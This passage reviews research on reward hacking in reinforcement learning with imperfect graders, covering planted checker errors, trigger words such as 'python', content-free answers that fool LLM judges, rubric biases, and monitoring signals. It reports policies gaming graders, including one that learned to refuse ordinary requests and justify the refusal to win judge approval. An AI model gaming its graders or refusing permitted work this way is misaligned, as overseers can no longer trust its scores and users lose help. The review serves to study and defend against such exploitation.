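When half the answers are wrong, a wrong answer with the phrase has an average advantage of about +0.80, compared with +0.60 for a right answer and −0.63 for any other wrong answer. Training therefore reinforces the phrase more strongly than correctness from the first step. If the policy learns to put the phrase in all of its wrong answers but none of its right ones, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rises to 1, and J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

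The policy might also add the phrase to its right answers. The grader then accepts everything, so J is zero and learning stops but does not reverse. Which outcome occurs presumably depends on how compatible the phrase is with solving the problem.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues studied which grader errors a policy can learn to exploit, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one kind of error at a time in the checker and used it to train two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training lasted 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four answers per problem. They used the checker without planted errors as the reference judge.

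The table gives the share of new problems that each policy solved in one attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

| Errors planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
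| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends close to the clean result, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short after random rejections. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the clean result, and in a collapse, accuracy falls.

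Systematic false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every right answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words into its answers, which confused the program that identified the language. Both then learned the arithmetic. If a grader rejects every answer in an entire subject area, a policy cannot earn a reward there by changing how it writes its answers.

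False positives were more damaging. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from.

For each of the two trigger words, the policies learned a habit associated with that word. They opened with "Certainly" and then did the sum, mostly correctly. For "python", they wrote something resembling a program, followed by an invented output, instead of doing the arithmetic. Both habits earned full reward.

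The "python" collapse happened even though J never went below zero. The checker accepted every right answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate, which cannot be negative. Under the rule for random errors, the worst result would have been no learning. The collapse probably happened because a policy that can solve a fifth of the sums gets a reward for only a fifth of its genuine attempts, but gets one every time it writes fake code.

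The Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" kept most of its ability. It solved 90.0% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% for the cleanly trained policy. The policy trained with "python" solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

### Which triggers do the most damage

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

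C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in S_t

S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, |S_t| is their number, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage that answer yᵢ would get from a perfect grader. The conditional advantage C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. For example, in a group with one right and three wrong answers, the true advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right answer and one wrong answer, C(t) is about +0.58. If it appears in two wrong answers, C(t) is about −0.58.

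They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
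| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers correlated with good answers spread along with them and led to plateaus. Triggers correlated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to disappear if they were rare. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same conditional advantage, yet the run with one trigger ended near the clean result and the run with the other ended near zero. In the collapsed run, the policy repeatedly output the prompt's instructions.

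Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning in rubric grading because computing it requires the rewards a perfect grader would give. A developer could estimate it on a sample with a reference judge, but would have to know which triggers to look for.

A lower error rate did not make a grader safer either. One version of the checker accepted near misses both above and below the right answer, while another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version initially accepted fewer wrong answers but trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides don't favour a direction.

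A trigger does less damage to training when it works less reliably. When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited the trigger, and learning was nearly normal. These results are encouraging for language-model graders whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next. However, right answers always passed in this experiment, which gave them an advantage over a trigger that sometimes failed. That advantage would be smaller with a real grader that also rejects some right answers.

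Replacing the faulty checker with an exact one on every tenth step also helped, because learning was then delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no signal, so the policies learned almost entirely from the steps with the exact checker.

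The same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared in OLMo3-32B and in repeat runs with three random seeds. The results were different for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. But when the grader accepted near misses, training collapsed at most tolerances, whereas the base models had only reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already get close to the right answer. If so, a more capable policy can be more vulnerable to some grading errors.

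### Biases planted in a rubric grader

An exact checker with a planted rule is a simple stand-in for a language model reading an essay. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to the real setting. Their policy was Qwen3-4B. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded answers against a rubric, and another checked for a single irrelevant feature. The training reward was

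reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The rubric score without the bonus served as the reference reward. It comes from the same model that grades during training, so it can reveal exploitation of the planted bias but not of other biases the model may have.

Four preferences were planted, one at a time, on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight combinations. The last column below gives the step at which there was both a clear gap between training reward and reference reward and frequent use of the preferred feature in high-scoring answers.

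| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | A set output format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Instructions | Phrases of blessing | not given | not observed |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
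| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| HealthBench | A set output format | not given | not observed |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On both tasks, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. This fits the arithmetic results, where triggers that appeared in good answers became more common as those answers did. The relationship is based on six runs, but it also held when Wang and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger. They suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to find them in time.

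Once the policy found a feature, use of that feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The set output format spread much more slowly. When asked directly to produce that format, Qwen3-4B did so 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. So a policy may find a grader's weakness but lack the skill to exploit it quickly.

Exploitation lowered the quality of the policies, though not always below that of the untrained model. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and clean training raised this to 47.4. The score was 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus and 43.2 after training with the bonus for blessings. On the instruction-following test, all three exploited biases left the policy worse than the untrained model.

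Wang and colleagues also built an auditing agent to detect from training logs when exploitation began. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus or which feature earned it. The agent compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and measured when the change began. In five of the six runs, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, where the output format had spread gradually, its estimate was 82 steps late. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. Every run contained exploitation of one planted bias, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

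### Triggers that policies found unaided

Ordinary language-model graders also have exploitable errors that no researcher planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across some when a training run collapsed. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short stock phrases of the sort that usually precede a solution, which the grader accepted.

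One test gave many graders ten answers with no real content, some of them a single punctuation mark. On a benchmark covering several subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted such answers 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted 9.0%, so the larger of the two Qwen models was much easier to fool. Asking the grader to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

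Newer graders also vary in how often they accept content-free answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one such answer on 84.7% of maths problems, while the related Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 they tried on at most 1.5% of problems.

A grader that accepts meaningless answers causes trouble only if the policy produces them. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested whether a policy would produce such answers without being shown any. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader, and estimated true accuracy by comparing answers with the reference answers. In 5 of 10 runs, the policy collected at least 200 undeserved rewards, which they count as a collapse. On an easier set of problems, this happened in 3 of 10 runs. Of all the wrong answers the grader accepted, 88% were completely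 empty.

The policy exploited this grader even though the grader had about 60 times as many parameters. When Li, Wu and Liu used a 7-billion-parameter policy with the same grader, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 undeserved rewards. The stronger policy solved more problems and still exploited the grader, but to a lesser extent.

*PROBE* (2026) describes a case outside mathematics. The policy was an auditor that tries to get tool-using agents to break their rules. Part of its reward came from a language-model judge that looked for violations. One rule required an agent to get explicit confirmation before making a change. The number of violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302 during training, but an exact check confirmed none of them.

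### Hardening the grader

Both groups that worked on meaningless answers tried retraining the grader. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned graders with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. These graders accepted almost none of the meaningless answers, and the 7B version still agreed closely with human verdicts on normal answers. Zhao and colleagues did not use these graders to train a policy.

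Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that fooled the original grader, added them to its training data as wrong answers, and repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with the retrained grader. None of the 20 runs collapsed. On the harder problems, the average number of undeserved rewards per run fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

The protection also covered empty answers, the policy's main exploit, which fell from 11,594 to 74 across the two sets of problems. But strings from a fresh search still fooled hardened graders 8.75% to 31% of the time, according to Gupta and Joshi. These triggers are also easy to label, since an empty answer is plainly wrong. An answer that merely claims to satisfy the rubric would be harder to turn into a training example.

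### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how exploitable it is. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more accurate at checking maths answers by fine-tuning it. When they trained a policy with this grader, the grader's rewards drifted away from those of the reference judge, GPT-4o, and training collapsed. Training with the original model did not collapse, although that model also accepted many meaningless answers in tests.

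Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation. A policy can exploit an error only if it produces the trigger and the grader accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the trigger × share of those that the grader accepts

With 256 answers per step, a trigger that appears in 1% of answers and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step. A trigger that appears in 3% of answers and passes 30% of the time has a higher exposure, about 2.3, even though the grader rejects it a larger share of the time.

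One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with seven different graders and used a rule-based checker as the reference judge. The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trigger it exploited first had the highest exposure. That trigger had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and was the most common in only two.

These experiments included the fine-tuned grader from Huang and colleagues' study and the model it came from. The fine-tuned version was again more accurate overall (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the grader more likely to accept the particular meaningless answers the policy was producing.

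Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers, the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of answers that the grader accepts. On hard problems the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of answers at the start, which gives an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted around 64%, which gives about 0.7. A trigger also has to pass more often than the policy's average answer to gain anything, and that is harder when most honest answers pass. A policy stronger than its grader should therefore have less to gain from triggers on problems it can solve. It would still have a lot to gain on those it can't.

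Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one trigger. When this was the trigger the policy had originally exploited, the policy switched to another, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

The main weakness of the study is that the policy would rarely have produced these triggers on its own. Before the experiment, only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained one, and control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to produce the triggers at chosen rates, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in most runs. Exposure predicted which trigger the policy exploited first equally well in six further runs that replaced only 3% to 3.8% of examples. The study is good evidence about which known trigger a policy will exploit first, but weaker evidence about triggers that nobody has thought to look for.

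### Exploitability and error rates across studies

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's harm depends less on how often the grader makes it than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. Policies can tolerate a large share of random errors because they cannot learn to cause them, but a rare error can ruin training if it is easy to trigger.

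Some systematic errors are also fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the existing errors in a widely used set of programming tests, without adding any. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 steps. The errors were confined to particular problems with inadequate tests, so the policy could not learn a general way to exploit them.

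The evidence for the survey's conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results each come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and grader. The reliance on Qwen matters because model families seem to differ in how readily they exploit errors. In one study, researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples showed a policy cheating on its tests. Two Qwen models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others did so little or not at all.

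It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to rubrics. Except for Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, the main training experiments above used a single yes-or-no verdict, so one successful trigger earned the full reward. With ten equally weighted criteria, a trigger that makes the grader wrongly mark one as met earns only a tenth of the reward, and the policy must still satisfy the others to earn the rest. But rubrics give partial credit, so even a small undeserved gain can decide which of two similar answers training reinforces.

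## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak grader

Exploitation is easy to see when researchers plant the grader's biases themselves, because they know what to look for. With an ordinary grader and rubric, nobody knows in advance which verdicts are wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models regrade the policy's answers throughout training.

### One policy, two graders

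The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once for each combination of training set (12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts) and grader (GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B). All other settings stayed the same. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served only as reference judges.

On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. GPT-4o-mini was especially lenient in science, where 19.8% of its verdicts were false positives and 4.4% were false negatives.

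These figures are all shares of the same total and add up to 100%, so putting the two error figures into the formula for discrimination, 1 − m − f, gives the agreement rate. To calculate discrimination, f must be a share of the criteria that an answer fails, and m a share of the criteria it meets. If the medical answers met 30% of their criteria, f is 10.3/70, or about 15%, m is 6.8/30, or about 23%, and discrimination is about 0.63 instead of 0.83. The 30% is a guess, but a plausible one, since the panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available medical points. On the same guess, GPT-OSS-120B has a discrimination of about 0.82.

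Both values are well above zero. If the errors were random, both graders should have kept improving the policy, with GPT-4o-mini taking longer.

### How much of the new reward was undeserved

The training reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply in both domains, but the panel's reward for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

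To trace the difference, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 steps apart. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × n × u) / Σ(w × n)

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. Here w is the criterion's weight, n is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 if not, and u is 1 if all three reference judges reject it and 0 otherwise. If a policy is newly credited with criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the first is the only one that all three judges reject, the rate is 5/10, or 0.5. When the judges disagree about a criterion, the credit counts as deserved, so the true rate is probably higher.

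With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The starting rate of 39% is high for a policy that has barely trained, partly because of how the rate is defined. A criterion that the policy meets at both checkpoints never counts as new, but a mistake that the grader makes on one answer and not on the previous one does. The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, though it may have more than one cause. The policy may be learning to earn undeserved credit, or it may be running out of criteria it can easily learn to meet, which would leave mistakes as a larger share of the criteria that count as new.

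These training runs did not use HealthBench's prompts or rubrics, so the benchmark provides a check on the result. At every 50th step, GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Training step | HealthBench score, GPT-4o-mini as training grader | HealthBench score, GPT-OSS-120B as training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
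| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of grader made no difference for the first 50 steps. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at step 200 and had lost 19% of its gain by step 450, calculated from Mahmoud and colleagues' unrounded scores. They report the loss as 25%. Even at the end, the policy scored well above its starting point.

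### Three kinds of grading mistake

Across the four runs, the graders gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three kinds. An invented example shows how the three kinds differ. A parent asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics. The policy answers that the child doesn't need them, should rest, and should be watched in case the symptoms get worse.

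| Kind of mistake | Share of cases | Criterion wrongly credited | What the answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends rest and plenty of fluids | Any mention of fluids |
| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | The reason, which a reader could guess |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Advises urgent care if the child struggles to breathe | This advice, though the answer touches on the same topic |

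GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. These proportions are approximate because language models both diagnosed and sorted the mistakes.

A policy can cause any of these mistakes without a trigger word like "python", just by writing something close to what a criterion requires. A long answer that touches on many topics will often do that. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and to 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B.

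### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs the rubrics but no judge. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. It then computes how probable each answer is, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without:

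gap = average of [ℓ(answer, given the prompt) − ℓ(answer, given the prompt and the rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability the policy assigns to each token of the answer. If ℓ averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.5. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with access to the rubric. It moves towards zero as the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

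In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, because any two curves that climb and then flatten will correlate strongly. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

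The answers written with the rubric in view did not get worse during training. If they had, the signal would have broken down. On medical prompts, the panel gave these answers 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 during training with GPT-4o-mini. The untrained policy scored about twice as high with the rubric as the trained policy ever did without it.

In runs with three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for training to the end. All of these losses are small. Under the weak grader, the policy mostly stopped improving but did not collapse. The gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it would not reveal a bad rubric.

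### Was the weak grader weaker than the policy?

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives benchmark scores for GPT-4o-mini and for the three Qwen models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with it.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) | 63.1 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 40.2 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 49.5 |
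| MATH (competition problems) | 70.2 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.4 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 74.9 | 52.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 |

GPT-4o-mini is better than the 7B policy at everything here except maths. It is roughly level with the 14B policy and mostly behind the 32B one.

The exploitation rate on medical prompts nevertheless rose similarly with all three policies, from near 39% by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, so they did improve more, but the undeserved share of their new credit grew just as much. Over this range, it made little difference whether the grader was better or worse than the policy at solving problems. The grader's reliability in applying the criteria seems to have mattered much more, since replacing it with GPT-OSS-120B kept the exploitation rate low and flat.

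The evidence comes from only one weak grader in one domain, with a single run for each size. A 32B policy is only moderately stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so these runs do not show what would happen to a policy much stronger than its grader.

GPT-4o-mini was also a decent grader by ordinary standards. On medical answers that human experts had marked, it scored 76.3 on macro-F1, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. In science the scores were 74.5 and 80.1. A developer who saw only these scores might well have chosen GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model.

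### What a better grader did not fix

Exploitation stayed low with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, but the policy trained against it was still worse in some important ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained medical policy with the untrained one on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric.

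On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but its factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and its conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion, so an extra paragraph can gain points and rarely loses any. Of the total weight in 12,956 criteria, 90.2% went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid or to checks that its claims were correct. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded.

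The policy accordingly met more of the inclusion criteria, with the weighted share rising from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of inclusion criteria met. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mainly from making more claims.

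Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, and they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. As a rough comparison, HealthBench's rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on inclusion, and the same trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. This fits the explanation, although the prompts differ too.

The 78.4% also depends on the judges' prompt, which asked them to pay special attention to factual errors and told them to rate a long list containing several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they favour the untrained policy's shorter answers, and a more neutral prompt might have produced a smaller majority.

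Training with the better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, still helped. The overall rating fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 after training with GPT-4o-mini. A more accurate grader reduces undeserved credit, but it cannot penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. HealthBench scores have a similar limitation because they also come from rubrics. When GPT-OSS-120B was the grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose by about half during training, while judges working without a rubric came to prefer the model it started from.

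### Is there an accuracy threshold?

Gupta and Joshi cite 81% as a grader accuracy that harms a policy and 92% as one that helps it. Both figures come from an experiment in *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). VerifyBench is a set of 2,000 answers to reasoning questions, half of them right. A grader decides whether each answer is correct, given the reference answer.

Yan and colleagues then used several of the graders they had tested to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems. Training with GPT-OSS-20B (94.8% accurate on the benchmark) or Qwen3-4B (92.0%) clearly improved the policy. They report that less accurate graders could leave the policy worse than before training. Qwen3-1.7B, at 81.1%, was the most accurate language model among these weaker graders.

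The 81% and 92% figures are the scores of particular models. Yan and colleagues do not propose a threshold, and they trained no policy with a grader that scored between those two figures. If there is a threshold, it could lie anywhere in that range or vary with the task.

The result is still surprising. Half the benchmark's answers are right, so discrimination is twice the accuracy minus 1, or about 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B. Random errors at that level should slow a policy's learning without making the policy worse. Either the grader's errors were systematic, or it was much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. The second is easy to believe, since its accuracy fell to 51.5% on a harder set of 1,000 answers that stronger models had disagreed about.

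These figures should not carry over directly to rubric grading. Yan and colleagues also tested 12 models without the reference answers, and none reached 81%. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% with the answers to 78.9% without them. A rubric gives the grader some of the information in an answer key, so a rubric grader probably performs between these two conditions, depending on how specific its criteria are.

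### Small and large graders on code

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used a task closer to rubric grading. They trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In two of the runs, a language model read the code without running it and predicted which tests it would pass. The reward was the share of tests predicted to pass, much like a score on a rubric with three criteria. They measured the reference reward by running the tests on 90 other problems.

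| Grader used in training | Best reference reward | Final reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Actually running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The policy trained with the 4B grader, which is half its size, did best at step 39. After that, the grader's reward kept rising while the reference reward fell, as also happened with GPT-4o-mini. Both graders recognised more than 90% of the tests that the code passed, but a larger share of the 4B grader's approvals were wrong.

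Random errors did much less damage on the same problems. When Plesner and colleagues ran the tests but flipped 10% of the individual results at random, the final score was 0.852. Their optimistic title is based mainly on experiments of this kind. They do not know the 4B grader's error rate on a fixed set of answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the number of errors and how much from their pattern. They also did only one training run with each language-model grader.

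Qwen3-30B-A3B did well here, but a model of the same name was the most lenient candidate on medical rubrics. Although the settings may have differed, these results are a reason to name the task when calling a model a weak or strong grader.

### Graders that reason before they score

A developer can also try to improve a grader by letting it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared graders with and without this step on general user requests. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and used these graders to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

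The graders that scored immediately ranged from 1.7B to 14B parameters, and every policy trained with one ended up hacking it. The policy's training reward approached the maximum while its reference reward fell. Larger graders delayed the hacking and let the reference reward reach a higher peak, but none prevented it.

Liu and colleagues also gave the 14B grader rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each prompt. The grader's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still hacked the grader.

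GPT-OSS-120B's scores for policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning graders kept rising, with a steep rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, but these scores did not show that the graders had solved the problem. In the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader consistently declined ordinary requests and added text designed to convince a judge that declining was correct. GPT-OSS-120B still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

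The trick also worked on a second judge that was much stronger than the 4B training grader and had no part in the experiment. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 8B Llama policy scored 89.6%, above several frontier models of 2025.

Reasoning alone does not explain this. The 4B and 8B graders had first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the 4B grader's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B barely changed (85.1 compared with 85.9), but policies trained against it showed the ordinary pattern, in which the reference reward falls. Perhaps the imitating graders had picked up GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its standards, so both overrated the same answers.

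A rising reference reward therefore doesn't prove that a policy is improving. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is harder to fool, because its members come from three companies and the reference reward depends on their agreement. Their exploitation rate is easier to distort, because it counts a credit as undeserved only if all three judges reject it, so a policy can hide the mistake by fooling one of them. The researchers acknowledge that the judges and the training graders may share some failures.

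### Why small graders can also succeed

These findings are consistent with the good results from small graders, such as the 1.7B models that Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used. The results differ partly because the experiments make different comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical policy finished 0.063 above its starting score on HealthBench, and with the 4B grader, the coding policy finished 0.165 above its own starting score. Some of the coding gain may have come from learning to format code properly, since answers without a code block lost points. Both runs still count as successes if the question is only whether a weak grader can improve a policy, but they look like failures when compared with training under a better grader or with their own earlier peaks.

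The length of training matters for the same reason. At step 50 the two medical policies were level on HealthBench, and anyone who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that a weak grader is as good as a strong one. Changing the rubrics during training, as Li and colleagues did, may also give the policy less time to learn patterns in how the grader scores, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

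The criteria differ as well. Checking an answer for the number 144 leaves little room for partial credit or loose matching. About half the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined was also on specific statements, but many of these have several parts. One criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The criterion contains all the knowledge needed for grading, but a grader that doesn't check every part can credit an answer that mentions only the rise in plasma.

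Finally, some successes depend on which model did the evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used nearly the same pairing as the weak medical run, and GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test on which their policy improved. In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Some of the earlier improvement is probably real, because GPT-4.1 also scored the weakly graded policy above the untrained one, but we can't tell how much from the scores of the grader used in training.

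## Policies that grade their own answers

Like grading by a weaker model, self-grading works only if checking an answer is easier than producing one, or if the rubric supplies what the grader lacks. If the grader is a frozen copy of the untrained policy, it also falls behind as the policy improves.

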